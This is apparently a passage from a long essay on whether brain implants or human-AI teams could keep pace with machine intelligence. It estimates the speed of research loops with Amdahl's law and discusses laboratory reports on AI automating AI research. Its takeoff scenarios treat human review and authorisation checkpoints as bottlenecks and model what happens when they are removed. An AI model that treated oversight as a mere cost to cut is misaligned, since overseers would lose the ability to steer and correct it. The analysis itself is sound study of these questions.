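The Davis result is the most convincing, although it isn't the fastest. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, communicated more than 183,000 sentences and rated 92% of them accurate or mostly correct, according to UC Davis Health (2026). 江流川 (2026) reports in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that Harrell used his implant for more than 3,800 hours over 19 months. 江流川 also notes that Neuralink hasn't said whether 75 words a minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant knew the sentences in advance.

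More data will take time. Neuralink's speech trial runs until October 2028, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that the trial will enrol about six people and mainly measure harm from the device or surgery in the first year, with speech performance as a secondary measure.

People usually talk at around 160 words a minute, so every implant in the table is slower than ordinary speech. That hardly matters to someone who can't speak, but it means none of these devices yet gives other people a faster way to talk to a computer.

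### Input, output and the thinking in between

A faster connection between brain and machine helps only if the connection is the slow part. An implant could help if information enters the brain too slowly or decisions leave it too slowly. It is much less clear that an implant could help if the slow part is the thinking in between.

Getting information into the brain looks like the least likely problem. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured the signals that guinea-pig retinas produce and scaled them up to the human eye, which gave about 10 million bits per second. Reading uses a tiny part of that. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter when the reader can use the preceding text to guess what comes next. At four words a second and five letters a word, a reader takes in about 20 bits per second. The comparison is rough, because the eye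 sends a picture of the page and the brain has to extract the words from it, but the capacity of the optic nerve is not what limits reading speed.

Estimates of output depend on how predictable speech is assumed to be. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in 2019 that speakers of 17 languages conveyed about 39 bits per second on average. They treated each syllable as predictable only from the one before it. Shannon's estimate uses more context and gives about 13 bits per second for English at 160 words a minute. By the same method, Neuralink's 75 words a minute carry about 6 bits per second.

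To estimate the rate of thinking, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, looked for tasks whose speed isn't limited by the senses or the muscles. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) discusses blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, in which the solver studies the cube and then turns it without looking. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to roughly 12 bits per second. The eyes could have delivered far more in that time, and the fingers weren't yet moving. Typing, video games and memory contests gave similar results, and Zheng and Meister estimated the rate of deliberate human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. They suggested that Musk use a telephone instead of his implant, because they predicted that he would communicate with a computer through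 the implant at about that same rate.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Human retina, scaled up from guinea pigs | 10,000,000 |
| Vinge's 1993 guess for a link through the optic nerve | 1,000,000 |
| Vinge's 1993 guess for a simple link | 100 |
| Speech, with each syllable predicted from the last | 39 |
| Speech, with words predicted from their context | 13 |
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.32 |
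| Deliberate behaviour, according to Zheng and Meister | 10 |
| A mouse in able-bodied hands, according to Neuralink | 8–10 |

Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who could otherwise only pick from menus. He was too cautious, since Harrell leads a fuller life on far less. He was right that a slow link wouldn't need precisely placed electrodes, because people can learn to use an imperfect one. He expected a fast link to be far harder, since engineers would have to understand the fine structure of vision and place an enormous web of electrodes. He thought adding to the brain's existing pathways would be harder still, and suggested experiments on animal embryos with the electrodes already in place as the brain formed.

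Electronics probably won't keep the simple link below 100 bits per second for long. *Think Fast*, from Neuralink's rival Paradromics, reports more than 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company designed. In the test, researchers played sequences of tones to sheep and worked out from the animals' brain activity which tones they had heard. This measures how much information the hardware can carry, but a person would also have to produce 200 bits per second worth sending.

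Zheng and Meister's number has critics, including Paradromics, which counters with a figure of 465 bits per second for coordinating the body's joints. Zheng and Meister accept that the brain handles a large volume of signals in sensing and movement. They assign those signals to an "outer brain" and apply their low figure to an "inner brain" that makes choices. An implant that captured all 465 bits per second might control a robot body very well, but it wouldn't help its user follow an argument between two AI systems.

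A more serious criticism is that bits measure how many alternatives a choice excludes, but don't measure its worth. A surgeon who decides whether to operate conveys one bit, perhaps after an hour's thought. A person could therefore add a great deal to a machine's work while communicating very slowly. This supports the case for human-machine teams, but it weakens Musk's argument, because a wider channel adds little if a few well-chosen bits carry most of the value.

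A better reply from supporters of implants is that a device might pick up useful signals that never pass through a deliberate choice. In 2006, Adam Gerson, Lucas Parra and Paul Sajda showed people ten photographs a second and used scalp electrodes to detect the brain's response to pictures containing a target, such as a person in a landscape. A computer could then move those pictures to the front of the queue. Nobody can press buttons reliably at ten pictures a second. If one picture in a hundred contains a target, sorting them perfectly conveys only 0.8 bits per second, yet it could save an analyst hours. The method needed no implant, though implanted electrodes could probably pick up subtler responses.

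### An illustration with a thousand agents

Suppose one person supervises a thousand AI agents, each writing 50 words a second. Together the agents write 50,000 words a second. If the supervisor reads four words a second, they see one word in 12,500.

If an implant made reading a hundred times faster, the person would see one word in 125, and more than 99% would still go unread. Reading at 400 words a second would also mean understanding a 90,000-word novel in under four minutes, which requires faster thinking as well as faster input. If the number of agents then rose to 100,000, the person would again see only one word in 12,500.

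The numbers are invented, but the imbalance doesn't depend on them. Adding agents takes computing power, whereas making the reader faster would mean changing a brain. Supervisors of large human organisations face the same problem and rely on samples and summaries. An implant that raised the readable share to one word in 125 would still help somewhat, because the supervisor could check many more of the summaries against the originals, but the agents would still do most of the reading and choosing.

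### Bostrom's objections and the replies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that brain implants would lead to superintelligence, first because of the medical risks. Electrodes can cause infection and bleeding and can shift out of place, and he cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on some tests of attention and verbal memory. People with severe disabilities may accept such risks, but healthy people would want a large benefit.

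The record since then is mixed. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back, and Musk said only 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes were working. Neuralink changed its methods and reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants. It also claims to have recorded no serious harm from the device, but even zero cases among 21 participants would be statistically compatible with a true risk of up to about 13%. Merge Labs' approach would avoid cutting into brain tissue, but it would replace the risks of surgery with the unknown risks of altering neurons throughout a healthy brain.

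Bostrom next objected that enhancement is much harder than therapy, because a faster flow of data does little good unless the rest of the brain can make sense of it. Upgrading all the parts that do this would mean replacing most of the brain with a machine. Anyone who could build that machine would already have human-level AI, which would work just as well outside a skull.

Sumner Norman, a scientist at Merge Labs, told Core Memory that restoration and augmentation "live on a continuum", with the same technology first restoring lost functions and later creating new ones. Neuralink's cursor record supports this for output, since users may have gone from controlling a cursor far less well than people using a mouse to slightly better. The record isn't evidence about thinking, because paralysis hadn't impaired these users' reasoning and the trials didn't try to improve it.

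An enhancer also needn't upgrade the whole brain at once. The imaginary Tetris implant that Clark and Chalmers described rotates shapes quickly and does nothing else. Several such modules, for arithmetic or for remembering names, might together give a person impressive abilities without anyone having solved general intelligence.

But then Bostrom's remaining objection applies, which is that healthy people can get most of these benefits from machines outside the body. An implant that read out silent speech would do roughly what a microphone and speech-recognition software do already. Supporters can reply that people often won't bother to take out a phone, phrase a question and read the answer. If the answer arrived in a tenth of a second, they might check a fact in the middle of a sentence, or compare ten options instead of two. Licklider found that he spent most of his working time getting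 into a position to think, and an implant might save some of that time. Glasses and earphones could probably save most of the same time, so removing the small delay that remains would have to justify the implant's risks.

Bostrom was also sceptical about skipping language and sending ideas straight from a computer to a brain, because brains don't share a standard format for complex ideas the way computers share file formats. Neuralink's latest work reduces a simpler version of this problem. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, after which some users had to recalibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. It now hopes to pool data from different users. However, the recordings come from the motor cortex, where the model's predictions can be compared with the movement of a cursor or hand. The method would be much harder to extend to abstract thoughts,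 such as those about tax policy, because there is no movement to compare them with.

### Whose intelligence has grown

In November 2026, CHIP Polska's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* described a participant who used his implant to send instructions to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. According to the headline, Neuralink has connected a human brain to artificial intelligence. CHIP Polska adds that the features are prototypes that one person has tried, and that Neuralink hasn't published how accurate or reliable they are.

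The location of the electrodes matters little. The man chose the goal and Grok did the rest, as it could for anyone who typed the same instruction. Without Grok, he could still type with his implant, but he would have to do the task himself. The implant gave him access to Grok, which is very valuable to someone who can't use a keyboard, but it didn't make either of them better at the task.

Harrell's speech implant gives a different result. He can't speak intelligibly without the device, which has no speech to decode without him, so the ability to communicate belongs to the pair. The thoughts are his, but the machine may contribute slightly to the wording, since speech decoders commonly use a language model to choose between similar-sounding words. Stanford's decoder did, according to Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*.

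A third kind of device would come closest to what Musk and Altman promise. In 2018 Robert Hampson, Dong Song and colleagues used electrodes already implanted in epilepsy patients' brains to stimulate the hippocampus, a region essential to memory. The stimulation copied the patterns of activity that had accompanied each patient's successful memories, and performance on memory tests improved by about a third. The stimulator can't remember a picture by itself, so M is zero and the improvement is synergy as well as augmentation. The patient still does the remembering. The study was small and the patients had epilepsy, which often harms memory, so it doesn't show that healthy people would benefit.

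An implant that let people keep pace with a superintelligence would have to do far more, and most of the reasoning would presumably happen in the machine. This raises the question of whether the person would have become more intelligent.

One answer is that implants would change the result. If the machine's conclusions come to mind as easily as memories, and the person relies on them in the same way, the machine is part of the thinker by the extended-mind argument. The person may be unable to say how the machine reached its conclusions, but most people can't say how their brains retrieve a name either, and they still take credit for knowing it. It would also be strange to call someone stupid if they could answer any question instantly and act on the answer.

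The other answer is that the person has only acquired an excellent adviser. A king with a brilliant minister can govern well without becoming brilliant himself. Getting the minister's advice faster, or directly into his brain, wouldn't change that. On this view, people become more intelligent only if they can follow the machine's reasoning, notice when it goes wrong and apply it to problems the machine hasn't solved for them.

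The yes answer supports Musk less than it seems to, because even if the machine is part of the person, the two may do no better than the machine would alone. Showing that the biological part still matters would require T to be higher than M, and moving the machine inside the skull doesn't raise T above M.

### Whether the person survives

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider raises a more personal worry. She imagines a shop that sells brain enhancements, including a package that gradually merges the buyer with AI, and asks whether the buyer would survive them. Her doubts concern radical changes, such as moving much of a person's thinking onto chips, and don't apply to an implant that lets someone control a cursor.

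Schneider considers the main theories of what makes someone the same person over time. If a person is a particular living brain, then replacing enough of it ends that person's life, however intelligent the result. If a person is instead a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, the material doesn't matter, but a radical enhancement may change the pattern too much. Another problem for the pattern theory is that a computer could in principle run a copy while the original person was still alive, and the two couldn't both be the same individual. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether chips can support conscious experience. If they can't, someone who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with chips would stop experiencing anything, perhaps without any outward sign.

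Defenders of enhancement usually reply that change is normal, since an adult thinks very differently from the child they once were and we still regard them as one person. If enhancement comes in small steps, each changing the person no more than a year of education does, it is hard to name the step at which the person dies. Schneider answers that gradual changes can still add up to a different person, and that there may be a dividing line even if we can't find it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters, and that it is enough for someone in the future to continue our memories, intentions and character. On his view, having a merged successor that kept enough of these could be nearly as good as surviving.

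It is uncertain whether brain implants would change the result, because the person who receives them might not remain the same person. In 1993, Vinge argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to grow or it will eventually repeat itself, and he wondered what fellow-feeling such a mind could have with "the soul that it was originally". The same question applies to a mind that grows fast enough to match a superintelligence. Its original memories might be a tiny part of what it knows, and its original aims might seem to it as a toddler's aims seem to us. Asking the patient after the operation wouldn't show whether the original person had survived, because a replacement with the same memories would also report having survived.

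## Estimating how fast each route could go

Whether people could keep pace with machines, with or without an implant, depends on how fast the machines improve. People still do some of the research behind each new model, so the rate of improvement depends partly on them. If they handed that work over to machines, progress might become far faster, slightly faster or even slower.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. In his 2014 book, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

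### Good's argument as a loop

In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine designs a better one. In a real laboratory, each cycle involves several kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a list of six from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. The cycle is self-improvement if machines do all six, and hybrid if people keep at least one, such as deciding what to work on.

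On both routes, each improvement can help produce the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, AI agents and automated tests can produce improvements together, so no single AI has to rewrite its own code. It adds that AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't prove that the process will sustain itself.

Suppose a machine takes 100 days to design its successor without human help, and each successor works twice as fast as the machine before it. The next generations take 50 days, 25 days, 12.5 days and so on, so any number of generations fits within 200 days. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for growth of this kind, in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Real capability can't become infinite, but it could grow very steeply before something stopped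 it.

Now suppose that people spend 10 of the first 100 days checking the design and deciding whether to build it, and that they need the same 10 days in every later generation. The first four generations take 100, 55, 32.5 and about 21 days, and no generation can take less than 10. By day 200 this loop has completed three generations, while the loop without people has completed all of its generations.

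*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that growth can't reach infinity by a finite date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. A human step that takes ten days rules that out, as would any other step with a minimum duration. But the hybrid loop in the example still settles at about 36 generations a year, and each could be a big improvement, since the human step limits how often improvements arrive and not how large they are.

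Both versions assume that a design twice as good can always be found. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham and colleagues disagree because ideas may become harder to find. Each generation would then have more work to do than the last, and the loop could slow down even with no humans in it.

### What one slow step costs

The cost of a human step within a single project is easier to calculate. Suppose the project takes one unit of time, and a machine does a share f of the work s times faster. That share now takes f/s. The rest still takes 1 − f, so the whole project takes (1 − f) + f/s. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

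speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If the machine is 100 times faster but people still do a tenth of the work at their old pace, f is 0.9 and the project goes about 9 times faster. If people do only a hundredth, it goes about 50 times faster. It goes the full 100 times faster only if people do none of the work. In the first case, even an infinitely fast machine would make the project only 10 times faster, because people would still take as long to do their tenth.

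But people are rarely the only slow part. Suppose a 100-day project includes 10 days of human review and 20 days of experiments. If a machine does the other 70 days of work 100 times faster, the project takes 30.7 days, a speed-up of about 3.3. If a machine also does the review 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 days, and the speed-up rises only to about 4.8. The speed-up cannot exceed 5 while the experiments take 20 days.

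To connect these figures with Bostrom's durations, we can suppose that getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years of research at today's pace. The ten-year figure is arbitrary, but the proportions between the resulting durations don't depend on it.

| What slows the work down | Speed-up | Ten years of research takes |
|---|---|---|
| People do 10% | 9.2 | 13 months |
| People do 1% | 50 | 10 weeks |
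| Nothing | 100 | 5 weeks |
| People do 10%, experiments take 20% | 3.3 | 3 years |
| Experiments take 20% | 4.8 | 2 years |

No row gives a fast takeoff, not even the one in which nothing slows the machine down. Compressing ten years into a week would take a more than 500-fold speed-up, or one that keeps growing during the takeoff as each generation improves the next. A fast takeoff therefore requires taking people out of the process, a strong feedback effect, and no other slow step.

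Anthropic has already hit such a bottleneck. As its model Claude produced more code, human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### When the shares can change

The formula assumes that the steps happen in sequence and that the amount of each kind of work stays fixed. Neither is quite true.

Steps can overlap, with people reviewing one design while the machine works on another. The slowest step alone then determines how often results are finished. In the 100-day project, that step would be the experiments, so a result could come out every 20 days, and automating the review wouldn't make results more frequent. Overlap is limited in a feedback loop, though, because a model can't help design its successor until the model itself exists.

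Work can also move around a blocked step. In August, OpenAI moved research on its most capable model, Astra, into more secure environments after signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI, one kind of training research used 59% less computing on models of Astra's class in the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so the human decision slowed one line of research much more than it slowed the total.

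The amounts of work can rise or fall. A machine that writes more code gives reviewers more to read, while one with better judgement might need fewer experiments. Economists account for this with a production function, a formula that relates output to several inputs and allows more of one to partly make up for less of another.

How much difference that makes depends on how easily the inputs can replace one another. A common version, the Cobb–Douglas function, raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results. If the machine's work has a share of 0.7 and increases a hundredfold, output rises by 100^0.7, or about 25 times. Amdahl's law gives 3.3 times for the same shares. Cunningham and colleagues note that an attempt to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing in AI research was inconclusive. Knowing how researchers divide their time is therefore not enough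 to determine which estimate of the increase in output to use.

### Whether removing the last person causes a jump

One view is that hybrids make takeoff gradual. Progress would speed up little by little as machines took over more of the research, because the work people still did would limit the overall pace. Society would see years of accelerating progress before anything like an intelligence explosion. Anthropic has described three possible futures, one of which is similar to this. In The Decoder's summary of that future, efficiency keeps improving while people keep control of the direction, and companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic places itself on that path. The other two futures are a stall, which it considers unlikely, and full self-improvement.

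The opposing view is that progress could speed up suddenly when machines take over the last human step. While people do a tenth of the work, progress can't go more than ten times faster, however capable the machine is. If the machine works 100 times as fast as people, the overall speed-up jumps from about 9 to 100 when it takes over that tenth. An observer who had watched only the pace of progress would have had no warning. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected something close to this. He wrote in 2008 that beyond a critical point self-improvement would reach superintelligence in weeks or less. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes this passage to dispute it.

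Defenders of the gradual view can answer that people will automate the last tenth in stages, with the human share perhaps falling to 5%, then 2%, then zero. But the speed-ups at those stages are 17, 34 and 100, so most of the gain still comes at the end. Raising the automated share from 50% to 55% increases the speed-up only from 2.0 to 2.2. Even if automation proceeded steadily, the speed-up would therefore grow slowly for a long time and then rise sharply.

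A better answer is that other steps will probably be slow by then. In the project that included experiments, automating the last human step sped up the work by only 48%. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much of the remaining time goes to human work and how much goes to steps that are slow no matter who does them.

It also depends on how good the machine is at the last step. People may keep a step because they do it better, in which case handing it over early would make research faster but worse. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put a 60% chance on an AI that could build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. Laboratories could look for early signs of this by applying the removal test to AI research, running some projects without their human steps and comparing the results.

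### Experiments limit everyone

Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argues that experiments limit the speed of discovery no matter who runs them. In his model, a researcher chooses ideas to test. The researcher spots the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks one at random. If a share r of all the ideas would work, the chance of picking one that works is β + (1 − β)r. Greater intelligence raises β, but every test takes the same time whoever chooses it.

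When almost every idea fails, a brilliant researcher (β = 0.9) finds good ideas 9 times as fast as an ordinary one (β = 0.1). The advantage falls to about 4.8 times if one idea in ten works, and to 1.7 times if half do. Intelligence helps most where good ideas are rare, but those searches also need many tests, which take time. In a simulation of physical research, even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where tests were 100 times quicker.

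The model probably understates what intelligence can do, because the researchers in it differ only in which idea they test next. A brilliant experimenter might also settle five questions with one test, or find a small experiment that predicts the outcome of a large one. Luuk's limit on the advantage, the ratio of the two values of β, depends on leaving out these possibilities. The size of the limit is therefore unsupported, though the argument that some time must go into finding out how the world behaves still holds.

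AI research is a difficult case for his argument because it is almost entirely digital, and he accepts that the bottleneck is weaker there. But experiments on large models use a lot of scarce computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. More intelligence could improve the choice of experiments without making more chips available.

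Luuk also simulated ten checkpoints where the researcher had to wait for human authorisation. In the digital setting, these reduced the superintelligent researcher's speed from 8.6 times that of the ordinary researcher to 2.8 times. The checkpoints slowed the superintelligent researcher proportionally more because the rest of its work took so little time.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. Much of the evidence therefore comes from companies reporting on systems they sell.

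By OpenAI's own count, its agents worked less than its research staff until June 2026, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. On September 6th the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

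The same figures show how much people still do. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That figure excludes failed tasks, and an AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. A day of an agent's running time also isn't equivalent to a day of human research, because the agent may spend it on something nobody would have paid a person to do. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

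Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 17th, 2026). Anthropic said that the share had been below 1% in February, that people supervised the work, and that its own models made the ratings. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

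The think tank RAND has suggested a threshold for this kind of measure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They say that forecasters who expect a long wait for human-level AI should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. By Amdahl's law, automating exactly half can at most double the speed of research. The threshold is therefore useful as an early warning, because AI systems would reach it while progress was still only moderately faster.

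### An outside estimate of the speed-up

The most important newer figure comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In November 2026 it published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic had let METR interview its researchers and see internal data, including scores for unreleased models.

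Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that capabilities, measured by Anthropic's own index of test results, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty, and found that growth in computing didn't explain the speedup.

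METR's figure is much lower than the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report for themselves.

| Speed-up | What went faster | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 2 times | Technical workers' own work, early 2026 | The workers, in a METR survey |
| About 4 times | Anthropic researchers' own work, April 2026 | The researchers |
| Up to 12 times | Some Anthropic employees' own work, October 2026 | The employees, in informal polls |
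| 1.9 times | Growth in the capabilities of Anthropic's models | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Some of this difference probably comes from overrating the tool or its user, but Amdahl's law could account for a lot of it. If half of the work went 12 times faster and the other half didn't change, the whole would go 1.8 times faster. The even split is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real shares. But an employee could be right about working 12 times faster on some tasks while the company barely doubled its pace.

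Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted the parts that METR considered most useful, and METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. The index may also exaggerate progress because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

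So far, the acceleration has come from the hybrid route. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work might soon matter more.

### Agents doing research alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the machine alone, without relying on a laboratory's account. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and web access to work on each question. The human researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question as they would any conference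 submission.

The agents did all of the engineering without help, but made no substantial progress on the questions. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them based on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished early with more than half their model budget unspent.

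Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the paper, also wrote the essay that treats AI as a normal technology, so they had a view to defend. However, a second run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model failed in nearly all the same ways, and the reviewers didn't consider either case close. Both companies have released stronger models since.

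Evidence on narrower tasks is mixed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 to spend on speeding up the training of a small language model. People competing in a contest to do this had already found 82 improvements, with each 1% gain taking roughly 16 hours of work. The Decoder reports that the models, working without people, made only small contributions. But Kirgis and colleagues list other experiments, including one on the same contest, in which agents reportedly did better than the human comparison. Machines seem closest to working without people on tasks where a program can score every attempt, and furthest from it where somebody has to decide what would count as an answer.

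### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even a twofold acceleration doesn't mean that a takeoff has begun. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, or how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
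- the gain in research effort from a more capable AI
- the gain in AI capability from better algorithms

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the gain in capability from better algorithms, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The remaining elasticity must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means one extra point on the index, the difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, has to make research at least 15% more productive.

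To estimate the actual gain, they used the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the Claude model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, so the true gain is probably even lower.

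This is only slightly reassuring, because the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. In the same formula, that would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% gain. But if the true speed-up were only twofold, the gain would be about 4% per point, below either threshold. The inputs are too rough to settle whether the loop already sustains itself, though the lower speed-ups suggest that it doesn't.

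METR's later estimate for Anthropic doesn't contradict this result, because a company that keeps adding researchers and computing power can accelerate even if it couldn't keep accelerating with only what it already has.

An acceleration might die out for several reasons. Some observers think that AI is only taking the low-hanging fruit, and in response *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Data or computing could also run short. Some components have a natural ceiling, so a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its efficiency. Yet two economists wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one of these limits isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

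An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and at improving its own algorithms, without getting much better at running a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could transform software without being a takeoff, because superintelligence has to cover virtually all domains.

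### Whether working with humans is the faster route

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both researchers at Meta, argue that people and AI systems doing AI research together, which they call "co-improvement", would reach superintelligence sooner and more safely than trying to remove people from the research. Most other arguments about speed assume that human involvement slows progress.

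They give three reasons. First, AI isn't yet good enough to improve itself without help. Second, people and AI currently excel at different things. Third, AI usually gets better at whatever its developers train it for, as happened with coding, so training it to collaborate on research should make it better at that. They add that researchers took many wrong turns before finding past breakthroughs, such as pairing a huge set of labelled images with a new kind of neural network. Their paper argues for a position and reports no experiment.

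The 100-day project can be used to test the claim. Each project took 30.7 days with people reviewing and 20.8 days without them, so keeping people is faster overall only if they make each project at least 48% more productive. Without slow experiments, a project would take 10.9 days with people and 1 day without them, and people would have to make it almost 11 times as productive. Slow experiments therefore help Weston and Foerster's case, because review adds proportionally less to the total time.

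For open-ended research in 2026, people probably clear the lower of these bars easily. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made almost no progress alone and recovered poorly from wrong turns, which Weston and Foerster consider a large part of finding a breakthrough. Anthropic's acceleration has also come mainly from AI that assists people. On narrow optimisation, where an agent can make hundreds of attempts and a program scores each one, human review may already take more time than it saves.

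But this evidence compares people using AI with AI working alone today. Weston and Foerster's claim is about where to invest, and a laboratory that spent the same effort on making its agents independent might reach superintelligence first, even if its agents were worse than a hybrid for several years. Nobody seems to have run the experiment needed to find out, which would give two similar teams the same computing power, have one train its models to collaborate with people and the other train them to work alone, and compare how much the models improved.

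Weston and Foerster also expect that co-improvement, if it succeeds, will produce a system able to improve itself. Once that system did as well without people as with them, waiting for people would only slow it down. Weston and Foerster still want people to remain a necessary part of decisions, but speed would no longer be a reason to include them.

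## Judging whether keeping humans involved is safer

Safety is the other half of Weston and Foerster's case for co-improvement. It could be a reason to keep people involved even after they start slowing the research down. Critics doubt that people would make the research safer, or that they could stay involved long enough to try, given the pressure of competition.

### The safety case for co-improvement

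Weston and Foerster want developers to train AI for research collaboration as deliberately as they have trained it to write code. New benchmarks would measure how well a model works with researchers, and new training data would raise its score. People and AI would share the work at every stage.

| Stage | What people and AI would do together |
|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Define goals, identify where current systems fail and propose unexplored directions |
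| Building benchmarks | Agree on what a solution must achieve, then write and refine the tests |
| Finding methods | Brainstorm architectures, algorithms, training data and code |
| Designing experiments | Plan how to test an idea, including which parts to remove to see what each contributes |
| Running experiments | Write the code and carry out the steps |
| Analysing errors | Study successes and failures, with AI covering large numbers of cases |
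| Safety | Develop the values and written principles that models should follow, and test them |
| Deployment | Put the research to use and note what further research is needed |
| Publication | Draft papers and check that they are correct |

Weston and Foerster expect AI research that keeps humans involved to be more transparent and easier to steer than self-improvement, because people could redirect the work at each step. A machine told to "solve AI" by itself might settle on a version of the goal that ignores human needs. People who had helped define the problem could notice the omission. Weston and Foerster also hope that AI with a superhuman grasp of machine-learning theory could help researchers build provably safe systems. They quote a paper that argues for AI that learns from its own experience but concedes that such learning gives people fewer opportunities to intervene.

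The claim that human involvement makes research more transparent comes from a position paper, and nobody has yet measured the effect. People who take part in each stage can object to what the machine does, but only if they recognise a problem. People often make a strong machine's results worse by overruling it. Even so, a reviewer who worsens the results overall could make the research safer by catching a rare but dangerous error, as a radiologist might catch a rare tumour.

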